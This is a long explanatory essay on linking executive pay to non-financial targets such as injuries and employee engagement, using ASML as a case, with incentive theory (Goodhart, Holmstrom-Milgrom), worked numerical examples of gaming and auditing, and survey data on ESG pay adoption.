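# Tying Executive Pay to Non-Financial Targets and Auditing How Those Targets Are Measured

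## How a non-financial target becomes pay, and what an audit checks

Senior executives of large companies receive a fixed salary plus pay that depends on results. Boards have long measured those results by profit, cash flow and the share price. Many now add non-financial targets, which are goals based on neither accounting figures nor the share price, such as fewer injuries, lower carbon emissions, better customer service or stronger cybersecurity. Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober (2024), in *Beyond ESG*, classified the pay targets of chief executives at 10,636 listed companies in 34 countries, using data from 2011 to 2021. By 2021, almost 40% of the companies had at least one environmental, social or governance (ESG) target.

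When a board sets a non-financial target, it wants to improve an outcome, such as how many people are hurt at work. It bases pay on a measure, the number or rating that decides whether the executive met the target, such as the count of injuries in the company's register. A site manager who persuades a worker not to report a sprained wrist improves the measure but not the outcome. Any way of doing this, whether permitted or forbidden, is called gaming. If the reported number is untrue, the gaming is falsification. An audit of the measure is one defence, but it protects against less than it may seem to.

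### From target to payment

Pay that depends on results comes mainly as an annual bonus, which rewards one year's results and is usually paid in cash, and a long-term award, which covers several years and is usually paid in shares. A compensation committee of board members (in Europe often called a "remuneration committee") sets the targets, judges the results and approves the pay. It gives each measure a weight, the share of the bonus or award that depends on it, and a payout scale, which converts the result into a percentage of the target pay. Most scales have a threshold below which the executive earns nothing for that measure, a target level that earns 100%, and a maximum beyond which better results earn no more.

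An executive might have a target bonus of $1m, of which 20%, or $200,000, depends on cutting injuries. The executive receives half of the $200,000 for a 5% cut, all of it for a 10% cut and double for a 15% cut, with the payout rising linearly between those points. If x is the percentage cut, the payout percentage is 50 + 10(x − 5) for cuts between 5% and 10%, and 100 + 20(x − 10) for cuts between 10% and 15%. The payment is target bonus × weight (here 20%) × payout percentage.

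| Cut in injuries | Payout percentage | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0% | $0 |
| 5% | 50% | $100,000 |
| 8% | 80% | $160,000 |
| 10% | 100% | $200,000 |
| 12% | 140% | $280,000 |
| 15% or more | 200% | $400,000 |

Suppose the company reports a 12% cut in injuries and pays the executive $280,000. An auditor then finds that the true cut was 8%, which should have paid $160,000, so the executive received $120,000 too much. If the company had 200 injuries the year before, a 12% cut means 176 this year and an 8% cut means 184. Each of the eight injuries missing from the register therefore added $15,000 to the payment.

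The shape of the scale matters as much as the weight. The executive gets nothing if injuries fall to 191, a 4.5% reduction, but $100,000 if they fall to 190, a 5% reduction. Recording or leaving out a single sprained ankle can therefore determine whether she gets the money, and whoever classifies injuries in December may well know it. Once the reduction passes 15%, the scale gives her no incentive to reduce injuries further.

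Some committees use a non-financial result as a modifier, a rule that raises or lowers a bonus already calculated from other measures. If the financial measures produced a $900,000 bonus and the injury result could multiply it by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the executive would receive between $810,000 and $990,000. A gate is a harsher rule, under which the company pays none of a stated part of the bonus unless it meets a condition. With a gate for fatal accidents on the injury part of the bonus, one death at work would cancel the $280,000 however good the percentage was. Any dispute would therefore be about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a contractor's death on the site counts.

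No formula can cover every circumstance, so committees usually keep some discretion, meaning the power to depart from the formula or to score a result by judgement. If injuries fell 15% because a strike closed the main plant for four months, a committee with discretion could decline to pay double for the drop. Committees can generally raise a payout as well as lower it. ASML's *Remuneration Policy for the Board of Management* (2025), for example, lets the non-executive directors of the Dutch maker of chip-making machines adjust a payout up or down if exceptional circumstances make the formula's result unreasonable.

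Deferral and clawback deal with errors that surface late. Deferral delays when the executive can use the money. ASML measures performance for its long-term award over three years, then bars executives from selling the shares for another two, except to cover tax. The bar still applies if they leave. Clawback is the recovery of pay already made, such as the $120,000 above. What a company can recover depends on the legal basis, and ASML has two. The Dutch Civil Code lets a company reclaim a bonus it paid on incorrect information about whether the executive met the goals. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule applies only after a company restates its accounts, and only to pay earned on financial reporting measures, so a wrong injury count would not trigger it.

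### ASML and the satisfaction of its staff

ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced semiconductors. In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told employees in a memo that their views of the workplace would count towards senior leaders' long-term awards, including his own. *ASML's CEO is putting his paycheck on the line for employee morale* (Arshad, 2026) reports that more than 38,000 of roughly 44,000 employees had answered the annual survey, and that the company's engagement index had dropped from 78% to 73.5%. Fouquet linked the drop to the upheaval that followed ASML's January announcement of plans to cut about 1,700 positions.

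The new measure, a "Workplace Experience Index", draws on six survey questions, including whether employees trust senior leadership to make the right decisions, feel safe speaking up, understand their roles and feel that their manager cares about them. According to Arshad, the memo gives neither the index's weight nor the date it will take effect.

But staff engagement was already part of ASML's executive pay. It had a weight of 6.7% in the long-term award for 2023–2025, according to ASML's *2025 remuneration report*. The measure was the gap between ASML's three-year average score and that of the best 25% of companies. Executives would receive half the target amount if ASML fell four percentage points short, the full amount if it fell two points short, and double if it drew level. ASML fell 2.3 points short, and the executives received 93.0% of the target amount for that measure. (A straight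 line between those points gives 92.5%; rounding of the score probably explains the difference.) A sloping scale is meant to work this way, with a narrow miss reducing pay only slightly.

For the 2026–2028 award, the engagement score and a companion inclusion score together carry 5% of the weight. Fouquet's long-term award at target is 300% of his salary, so the two scores are worth 15% of salary if he hits the target exactly. On his 2025 salary of €1,125,100, that is about €169,000 in shares at the price used for the grant, and twice that at the maximum. His salary, target bonus and target award total 550% of salary, and the two scores account for less than 3% of that total. On the old terms, "putting his paycheck on the line" overstates how much of his pay is at stake, though the new index could carry more weight.

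The old measure is also about to become less favourable to the executives. ASML's yearly engagement scores from 2023 to 2025 were 80.3%, 78.4% and 78.0%, which average 78.9%. The 2026 score is 73.5%, so the average for 2024 to 2026 falls to 76.6%. If the benchmark companies' scores stay the same, ASML's shortfall grows from 2.3 points to about 4.6. The plans starting in 2023, 2025 and 2026 all have a threshold of four points, and a 2024–2026 plan on the same terms would pay nothing for engagement. If the board replaces the old measure with the six questions, it will be making the change at a time that suits the executives. The executives will have more at stake than before if the board adds the questions to the old measure instead.

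ASML's Supervisory Board, the non-executive body that oversees management under Dutch company law, does the scoring with advice from its Remuneration Committee. After each period, the board assesses the results together with its technology, audit and ESG committees. The Remuneration Committee also engaged the external auditor to perform what ASML calls "certain agreed-upon procedures" on the reported performance.

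### Four jobs

Every plan of this kind involves four jobs: delivering the result, measuring it, checking the measurement, and deciding the pay. In the injury example, the executive and her plant managers deliver the result, the safety department keeps the register, an auditor checks the register, and the compensation committee decides the payment. Problems arise when one person or one chain of command holds two of these jobs.

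The two roles most often combined are delivering a result and measuring it. If the safety department reports to the executive whose bonus depends on its figures, those figures can drift in the executive's favour without anyone lying. The department's staff have to judge borderline cases, such as whether to count an injury that puts a worker on desk duty for a day or one that happens on his lunch break, and they know which answer their boss would like.

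A person who checks their own measurements will tend to overlook whatever they missed the first time, and if they do find a mistake, they have to admit it was theirs. The same is true of a consulting firm that designs a company's system for counting emissions and later vouches for the count.

An executive who delivers the result and also helps decide the pay can steer towards a target already within reach, or a measure that looks likely to improve. This risk exists to a small degree at ASML. Mint's *ASML's CEO faces a high-stakes test*, citing Business Insider, reports that the executive team chose the six questions that will affect its own pay. The team may have chosen well, since executives know where a company's problems lie. But employees can trust their own manager and understand their role and still think the reorganisation is a mistake, and the choice of questions determines how much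 that opinion counts. Under ASML's policy, the Supervisory Board selects the measures for the long-term award, so the index should affect pay only once the board has accepted it. The strength of this check depends on how closely the board examines the choice of questions.

Committees can also combine jobs. When a committee scores "leadership on safety" by its own judgement, it measures performance and decides pay in a single act, so an auditor has little to inspect except the minutes. If a committee does its own checking and finds an error after approving the payment, it must either correct itself in public or use its discretion to deal with the error less visibly.

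The jobs can rarely be separated completely, because the committee relies on managers for most of what it knows and the company pays the auditor. Still, one can usually identify who does each job in a given plan, and where the same party does two of them.

### What an audit can settle

Assurance is the stated conclusion of an independent practitioner, usually an accounting firm, on whether reported information is free of material error. It has two levels, limited and reasonable, and reasonable assurance is the higher level and requires more testing. For the injury count, the practitioner would start from the company's written definition of an injury and trace a sample of entries in the register back to medical notes to catch entries that do not belong there. The more important test is to check clinic visits, insurance claims and sick leave against the register, because sampling the register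 cannot reveal injuries that nobody recorded. The practitioner would then recalculate the percentage.

ASML's arrangement is more limited than this. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor performs a list of checks agreed with the client and reports what it found, but does not give an overall conclusion on whether the reported performance is right.

Even a thorough audit checks only whether the number is right. A board that wants to know whether the executive deserves the money also has to ask whether the measure is a good one, whether the target was hard, and whether the executive caused the result.

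An auditor checks whether a figure is right under the definition the company chose. ASML changed one of its definitions while the plan was running. After a US executive order restricted diversity programmes at federal contractors, the Supervisory Board removed American employees from the gender measures in the awards of executives based outside the United States. Under the new definition, women made up 28.8% of new entrants for 2023–2025, against a maximum level of 26%, and that measure paid double. An auditor can confirm that 28.8% is correct for the employees included, but not whether a board should change which employees are counted partway through a plan, even for a sound legal reason.

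How good a measure is depends largely on congruence, meaning how closely the actions that improve the measure match the actions that improve the outcome. An injury count at a refinery consists mostly of cuts, strains and falls. Better gloves and handrails will lower the count without changing the risk of an explosion, so the company could accurately report a 12% improvement in the year before a disaster. The average score on a staff survey can also rise without anyone at the company feeling better, because the most unhappy employees may have resigned since the previous survey.

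A target may be too easy. If injuries across the industry have been falling by 9% a year, a target of 10% requires only one extra percentage point, and a full payout for reaching it mostly rewards executives for keeping pace with the industry. Outsiders often lack the information to judge how difficult a target is. ASML's 2025 bonus had nine customer and strategic sub-targets, and the company kept all nine target levels secret as commercially sensitive. One sub-target, a customer trust survey weighted at a tenth of the bonus, paid the maximum of 150%. The published figures don't show whether ASML had a remarkable year with customers or set an easy target. Where outsiders cannot see the target, they can at least look at how often companies pay out on such measures.

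ASML tries to account for target difficulty in one part of its pay plan. Its Technology Leadership Index, a qualitative score worth 20% of the long-term award, includes a correction factor that adjusts the score when targets turned out easier or harder than expected. The idea is sensible, but it gives considerable power to whoever judges how hard the target was, because they already know the result.

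Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because it needs a comparison with what would have happened under a different executive, or under the same one without the bonus. Injuries fall when a recession idles the night shift, or when a company sells its most dangerous plant and the new owner records the injuries instead. Scoring ASML's engagement against other companies filters out some shocks that hit everyone, such as a pandemic, but it also lets executives gain when morale falls elsewhere. The 2026 drop in engagement, however, looks fairly attributable to management, since the chief executive himself blamed a restructuring that management had chosen.

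The questions can have conflicting answers for the same payment. The audit got the number right when it cut the injury bonus from $280,000 to $160,000. But if the industry's injuries fell 9% that year, the executive was still paid $160,000 for doing slightly worse than the rest of the industry.

### Why companies use such targets, and why critics object

Part of the case for non-financial targets is that some non-financial results are early signs of future profit. A company can raise this year's earnings by wearing out its staff, and the damage will not appear in the accounts until the specialists have gone. Martijn Hendriks, a researcher at Erasmus University, makes this point about ASML in the Swedish business article *Nu kan de anställda sänka chefens lön* (Dagens PS), saying that its employees are so specialised that they are very expensive to replace. The article also cites a finding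 by the polling company Gallup that business units with the highest engagement are on average 23% more profitable than those with the lowest. That is a correlation, from a firm that sells engagement surveys, and profitable units may simply be more pleasant places to work. Other targets concern harm to people who own no shares, such as injured workers or the neighbours of a polluting plant, whose losses may never affect the profit figure. Investors can also learn from the targets what the board thinks is important. Gantchev and colleagues found that companies with more pay metrics of all kinds win more shareholder votes for their pay packages and face fewer hostile proposals, and that boards tend to add metrics after many shareholders have voted against pay.

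Critics suspect that executives benefit more than anyone else from non-financial targets. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two legal scholars, argued in 2022 that the growth of environmental and social targets may reflect the power of chief executives and serve their interests in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A company can use a soft target with a secret threshold to pay executives money they would otherwise lose when the share price falls. Some economists add that such targets may be unnecessary, because investors who dislike a company's conduct can sell their shares, and executives will see the effect in the share price. This works less well for harms that investors do not mind. ASML's works council, which represents its Dutch employees, had a broader complaint about the 2025 pay policy. ASML's *Stakeholder feedback Remuneration Policy BoM 2025* records the council's view that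 higher incentive levels do not guarantee proportionally better performance, and its worry that a bigger annual bonus might encourage short-term thinking.

*Beyond ESG*, by Gantchev and colleagues, finds that companies often choose environmental and social targets in areas where they have recently done well, as critics would expect. It also finds that doing well on a target written into the contract adds only marginally to an executive's total pay. If that is right, these targets are not making many executives rich, and they probably give them little reason to behave differently.

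## What theory predicts when the outcome is hard to measure

The figures from Gantchev and colleagues suggest that non-financial targets give executives little reason to behave differently. A board might respond by attaching more money to the targets, but economists who study incentive pay have shown that this can make things worse. People work on whatever raises their pay, so a large bonus is safe only if the same work improves both the measure and the outcome.

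### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, with examples that included soldiers, doctors and the directors of orphanages. According to *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), Kerr mostly blamed a fascination with "objective" numbers and too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see.

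Gibbons also describes business cases he collected with George Baker and Kevin J. Murphy. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. An audit could have found those profits accurately recorded even though some of the repairs were unnecessary. Sears abolished the plan in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business across the state.

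The economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about central banks, also in 1975. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved reliably with it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target (Thomas and Uminsky, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, 2020). The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

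Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. Falsifying an injury register is an example of the first problem. The second can occur even when the register is accurate, as when a safety department spends the year handing out gloves while nobody inspects the pressure valves.

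Thomas and Uminsky also summarise a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant of the ways a target can come apart from its purpose. Applied to injuries, it looks like this:

- A measure differs from the goal partly by chance, so the plant with the fewest injuries this year was probably also lucky, and will do worse next year.
- A relationship can fail at the extremes. A plant that goes from 200 injuries to 150 has probably removed some hazards, while one that goes from four to none may have stopped writing them down.
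- The measure and the outcome can share a cause without affecting each other. Good maintenance reduces both injuries and explosions, but gloves reduce only injuries.
- Someone may set out to beat the measure.

Strathern's wording is too strong as a general rule. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that moved its windscreen installers from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose because the installers worked harder and the new terms attracted people who were good at the job. As Gibbons says, few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor. An executive's job is far broader and harder to monitor. Still, some measures remain useful after they become targets, and a board can't use either law to tell which ones will.

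### Noise, and work that nobody measures

Bengt Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that a company should base pay on an additional measure if it provides information about the executive's effort that the existing measures don't. A benchmark against other companies, like the one ASML uses for staff engagement, can meet this condition even though the executive has no influence on it, because it helps separate effort from luck.

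By this test, nearly any safety or customer measure deserves some place in a pay plan if it costs nothing to collect. Its weight should depend on noise, the part of the result that comes from luck or measurement error. Executives dislike uncertain pay, so a company that ties more of their pay to a noisy measure has to pay them more on average. The theory therefore predicts that pay will depend less on results where those results are noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes this prediction as the standard test of the theory, but studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have often failed to confirm it.

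But Holmstrom's 1979 argument concerns a single kind of effort, which the company always wants more of. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, dropped that assumption, and their main example was a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and essay writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measures basic skills well. They also mention a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating. Checking the test could expose her, but it would reveal nothing wrong with the results of a colleague who had stopped assigning essays.

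Their starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. Up to a point the builder doesn't mind working, so on a fixed fee he will divide his hours as the owner asks. But if the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on detail costs the builder money, and he moves all his time to finishing early. If a careless renovation is worthless to the owner, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, in which case a more accurate record of the completion date is worth nothing to the owner.

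Most cases are less extreme, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for them. When a company can measure only one of two tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one extra unit of measured work displaces, and it depends on how tiring the executive finds each combination of tasks. Suppose an hour spent on everyday injuries takes half an hour away from inspecting valves, and an hour of inspection does three times as much good. Then B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the company should pay nothing for reducing injuries. Noise in the injury count appears only in the divisor of the full formula, so reducing it can make a worthwhile bonus larger but cannot make a harmful one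 worthwhile.

A company can also encourage unmeasured work by paying less for whatever competes with it for executives' effort, which is usually profit. A board that fears its refineries are neglecting safety could cut the profit bonus instead of adding a safety bonus, and then nobody would have to measure safety or audit the measurement. The drawback is that executives would put less effort into profit.

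Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks on strong incentives and a colleague does the rest on a salary. This can work for a plant manager and a safety inspector, but it is harder to apply to a chief executive, who is responsible for both and decides how much money each of them gets.

### Congruence

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie formally defined congruence in 1994, calling it congruity. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker described performance measures by their distortion (lack of congruence) and risk.

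Gibbons explains the idea with two arrows, f and g, which show how much each kind of work adds to the outcome and to the measure, respectively. A bonus on the measure produces the right mix of work if the arrows point the same way, but work that does nothing for the outcome if they are at right angles. Ignoring noise, the best bonus rate is the length of f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them.

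Baker's work implies that a measure's past correlation with the outcome can badly mislead a board. The actions the measure rewards matter more, or in Gibbons's summary, "alignment is more important than noise". A company's earnings and its share price may move together because a recession hits both, but an executive whose bonus depends on earnings can still neglect work that would benefit the company only in later years. Similarly, injuries and explosions may both fall when a refinery runs at half capacity, but that correlation would not show whether an executive who reduces injuries also prevents explosions.

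### What an audit adds: a worked example

A small model, based on the papers above but using invented numbers, can illustrate how much an audit is worth for a good measure and for a poor one.

A refinery executive chooses how much effort to put into preventing everyday injuries (a₁) and how much to put into preventing explosions (a₂). The outcome is f·a, shorthand for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. With f = (1,1), a unit of either kind of effort does one unit of good. The measure is g·a plus noise, plus an amount m that the executive can add by falsifying the record. A plain injury count has g = (1,0) because it reflects only effort to prevent everyday injuries.

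Effort places a burden of ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²) on the executive, so each extra unit is harder than the last. Falsifying by m adds a burden of m²/(2k) in time, trouble and expected penalties. A larger k makes this burden smaller, and an audit lowers k. The executive's aversion to risk is r, and the variance of the noise is σ². The company pays a salary plus b, the pay weight, for every unit of the measure.

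The executive raises each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays, which gives a = bg. By the same reasoning she falsifies by m = kb. She falsifies more when falsifying is cheap, and also when more money depends on the number. The joint surplus of company and executive is the value of the outcome minus the costs of effort, falsification and risk:

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g + k + rσ²).

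The salary drops out, since it only moves money from one side to the other. The pay weight that makes the surplus largest, and the surplus it produces, are

b = f·g / (g·g + k + rσ²)

surplus = (f·g)² / (2(g·g + k + rσ²)).

Falsification and noise appear together in these formulas, and either one makes a strong bonus less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom also noted that a wasteful way of manipulating a measure can affect the best contract exactly as random error does.

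In the table, rσ² is 0.25 except in the rows for a perfect record. An executive who chose both kinds of effort purely for the common good would produce a surplus of 1.00.

| Measure | k | Noise term rσ² | Best pay weight b | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday injuries only, weak checks | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Everyday injuries only, audited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Everyday injuries only, perfect record | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
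| Both hazards, weak checks | 1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both hazards, audited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both hazards, perfect record | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Auditing the injury count raises the surplus by half, from 0.22 to 0.33. Two thirds of that gain would appear even if the company kept the bonus unchanged, because the executive wastes less effort on false records. The remaining third comes from raising the pay weight, which is safer once the count is more trustworthy. The company should skip the audit if it costs more than the 0.11 it adds.

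Removing all noise and falsification from the narrow measure raises the surplus only to 0.50, because the executive still earns nothing for preventing explosions and so does nothing about them. A measure that covers both hazards, with g = (1,1), produces 0.62 even with the weak checks. The board therefore gains more by choosing the broad measure than by perfecting the narrow one. An audit can reduce falsification and some of the noise, but it cannot fix a badly chosen measure. It also adds more when the measure is good, raising the surplus by 0.18 for the broad measure and 0.11 for the narrow one.

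The company's published safety record can mislead anyone who wants to know whether the audit worked, because it can get worse while real injury prevention improves. With weak checks and the best pay weight, the executive contributes 0.44 of real prevention and adds 0.44 of falsification, so the register shows 0.89 (the parts are rounded). With the audit and the higher pay weight, real prevention rises by half to 0.67 and falsification falls to 0.17, so the register shows 0.83.

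Even a congruent measure works poorly if it is nearly all luck. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* shows that congruence and noise together determine the surplus in models of this kind. In the example, the broad measure with weak checks stays ahead of the narrow one until its noise term passes 6, which is 24 times the value in the table. But measures based on rare disasters can be very noisy. Suppose a careless executive runs a 2% risk of an explosion each year and a careful one runs 1%. A bonus for three years without an explosion would go to the careless executive 94% of the time and to the careful one 97% of the time. Explosions are exactly what the board cares about, and no auditor could miss one, yet the two executives have nearly the same chance of earning the bonus.

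### Executives who would have done the work anyway

The model assumes that the executive does nothing without a bonus and that work on one hazard doesn't tire her for the other. Both assumptions make the bonus look better than it is. Gibbons's version also leaves out competition for attention, which he calls a potentially important omission. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, as most teachers do, and that a narrow bonus displaces this work. The surpluses in the table are gains relative to an executive who does no work, so if she would have inspected the valves on a plain salary, the injury bonus could leave the refinery worse off, with or without an audit. The danger may even grow if a committee takes a clean audit report as a reason to double the bonus's weight on injuries.

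Some of Kerr's critics objected that he expected too much from rewards. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) argues against making good conduct entirely the organisation's responsibility and leaving none to the individual. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that accounting researchers had reduced the question of rewards to bonus plans and stopped examining other ways companies influence behaviour.

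When an outcome is hard to measure, a board can also influence it through its choice of executive. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager who divides a fixed pool of resources between profit, which the company measures well, and "impact", which it measures badly. The manager knows better than the board where the resources would do most good. Strong pay for profit makes her use that knowledge, but also leads her to put too many resources into profit. A bigger bonus for impact would only encourage her to raise the impact score. The board does better to pay her strongly for profit and hire someone who cares more about impact than the board does, so that her own preference offsets the pull towards profit. However, a manager who cares too much about impact destroys value.

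*Misaligned Agents*, the earlier paper by Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), uses this logic to explain why companies that profess a commitment to ESG tie so little pay to it. Other writers have called this pattern window dressing. A small weight on ESG fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require looking at whom the board hired. Under the proposal, a board that cannot measure safety must instead judge how much each candidate cares about it, and every candidate has a reason to exaggerate.

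### Pay scales with steps and ceilings

In the model, pay rises by the same amount for every extra unit of the measure. Real payout scales have thresholds, changes in slope and maximums, which create opportunities to game the measure that are unrelated to congruence.

The injury bonus in the previous section starts at $100,000 for a 5% cut and is capped at $400,000 for a 15% cut. It can change an executive's appetite for risk even when the injury register is accurate. If she is certain to achieve a 4% cut, she will receive nothing. If she can swap that for an even chance of 0% or 8%, her expected bonus is $80,000, although the expected cut in injuries is still 4%. A certain 10% cut earns her $200,000, while an even chance of 5% or 15% is worth $250,000. She could make such a bet by putting the whole safety budget into one untested programme. Once she reaches 15%, she should avoid any risk,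 even a promising one, because a larger cut would not raise her bonus.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, analyse this kind of bet, which adds risk to a result without changing its average. They show that straight-line pay is the most profitable for the company if the executive is indifferent to risk and her losses are limited. Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the same reasoning to defend straight-line pay in their own model, and add that managers are unusually well placed to raise or lower risk.

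James Mirrlees made an older case for stepped pay in 1974, when he showed that a contract with a single hurdle and a heavy penalty for missing it can beat any contract in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. Gibbons points out that this works for someone who makes one decision and then waits for the result. An executive who sees the injury count every month can stop trying once she has cleared the hurdle. Boards also often set next year's target from this year's result, which gives executives a reason not to beat a target by much. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a Soviet factory saying about this, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%".

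So real plans probably lead to more gaming than the model predicts. A board could remove some of that gaming by flattening the scale, without hiring an auditor.

### Paying on judgement

Finally, the model omits a committee that can review the year and decide that the formula gave the wrong result. Employers often use judgement even where numbers are plentiful. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, observed that many employers avoid explicit contracts and prefer to reward performance subjectively and at their discretion. Gibbons gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for paying workers by the piece, where about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

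Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in 1994 that a supervisor or a board can often see that someone has done good work without being able to prove it to a court. A promise to pay for good work can therefore cover the valve inspections that the injury count leaves out. Gibbons cites evidence from Rachel Hayes and Scott Schaefer that boards do see good work that current performance measures miss. The part of chief executives' salary and bonus that those measures cannot explain helps to predict how the measures will change later.

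No court will enforce a promise to reward good judgement, so the company must have its own reason to keep it. Suppose a board has promised an executive $200,000 for good judgement on safety. If it refuses to pay, it saves $200,000 now, but she will never trust it again. The company will then have to use a formula to set her bonus, which leaves it $30,000 a year worse off. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $30,000 a year forever is equivalent to losing $300,000 today, so the board keeps its word. But if an audit improves the formula so that using it leaves the company only $15,000 a year worse off, the loss is equivalent to $150,000 today, and a self-interested board would break the promise. The executive can foresee this, so the promise stops motivating her.

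Baker, Gibbons and Murphy proved more generally that a sufficiently good formula can make promises based on judgement impossible to sustain. They also found cases in which a formula and a promise are worth having together but neither is worth having alone. Better auditing of the formula can therefore weaken or strengthen promises based on judgement, depending on how good the formula already is.

The main drawback of discretion is favouritism. A supervisor may reward the people she likes, and people who know this will spend time trying to be liked. In the model, her judgement is another performance measure, and flattering her is one way to score better on it.

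The theory also fits a board less well than it fits an owner. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy worried that an employer would withhold money the employee had already earned. Directors on a compensation committee pay with the shareholders' money and must keep working with the chief executive, so they are more likely to be too generous. Bebchuk and Tallarita suspect something similar of ESG pay in general. An executive who can no longer leave injuries out of the register may still benefit from winning the favor of the three directors who score her.

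## Large-sample studies of whether such pay changes results

When a company pays its chief executive to cut emissions and its emissions fall, nobody can tell from that company alone whether the pay caused the drop. Researchers therefore compare hundreds or thousands of companies over several years. Nearly all of these studies are about ESG targets, because commercial databases record which companies have them.

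### How many companies have such targets

*Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, by Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), covers 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. They write that the share of companies with an ESG target in executive pay grew from 3% in 2010 to over 30% in 2021. IESE Insight's *ESG-linked executive pay is on the rise*, a summary from the business school where two of them teach, gives 1% in 2011 and 38% in 2021. In *Executive Compensation and ESG Performance*, their summary of an earlier draft, they put the share at 25% in 2020.

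All these figures come from one database, which the shareholder advisory firm ISS compiles from companies' pay disclosures. The 1% and the 38% are shares of all the companies in it. ISS had processed only 3,065 companies for 2021, and those may not be typical, so the last complete figure is 25% for 2020. The study's statistical tests use only the companies that also have data on emissions, accounts and ownership. The share in that group was 2% in 2011 (21 of 887) and 31% in 2020 (1,198 of 3,835). These shares are higher probably because large companies are more likely both to have emissions data and to adopt ESG targets. The 3% for 2010 is the least reliable figure because ISS did not cover performance measures comprehensively until 2011.

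Even the 2011 figure looks too low. For *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) read through the pay disclosures of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by hand. They found social or environmental criteria at 24% of them in 2011, or more than 100 companies, compared with 21 in Cohen and colleagues' whole international group. Better record-keeping therefore probably explains part of the steep rise after 2011.

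For the years since, the usual source is the Conference Board, a business research group. It found ESG measures in the pay plans of 66% of S&P 500 companies in 2021 and 76% in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies* (Tonello, 2025) gives a slightly revised 77.8% for 2023 and 77.4% for 2024.

| Companies counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
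| All companies in the ISS database | 1% (2011) | 25% (2020), 38% (2021, incomplete) |
| Companies in the tests by Cohen and colleagues | 2% (2011) | 31% (2020) |
| S&P 500, by Flammer and colleagues | 12% (2004) | 37% (2013) |
| S&P 500, by the Conference Board | 66% (2021) | 77% (2024) |

Company size also explains why the United States can appear either ahead of or behind other countries in using ESG targets. In 2023 the Conference Board found ESG measures at 83% of US companies with revenue of $50 billion or more, but at 24% of those with revenue below $100 million. Cohen and colleagues' sample includes 2,243 US companies, many of them outside the S&P 500, and only 16.5% had used an ESG target at any time up to 2020. IESE Insight contrasts this with the European Union, "where 60% or more of companies use them", but only 420 of the study's 866 EU companies (49%) had used such a target.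 Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Portugal were above 60%, France and Germany came close, and Sweden had 17%.

### The American retreat

In the United States the growth stopped after 2023, and diversity targets fell the most. The number of S&P 500 companies with diversity measures in executive pay rose from 170 in 2021 to 251 in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). *Under pressure, US companies back off DEI pay metrics* (Kerber, 2025) reports that the consulting firm Farient Advisors found such measures at only 22% of the index by 2025, and attributes the drop to pressure from conservative activists and the Trump administration. Among the 100 largest US companies, the share fell from 83% in 2023 to 45% in 2025, according to IR Impact's *Use of the word 'diversity' in corporate disclosures drops sharply in 2025* (2026). All the counts show the same trend, but their levels differ widely. For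 2021, Fortune's 170 companies make up 34% of the S&P 500, whereas the Conference Board's figure was 52%.

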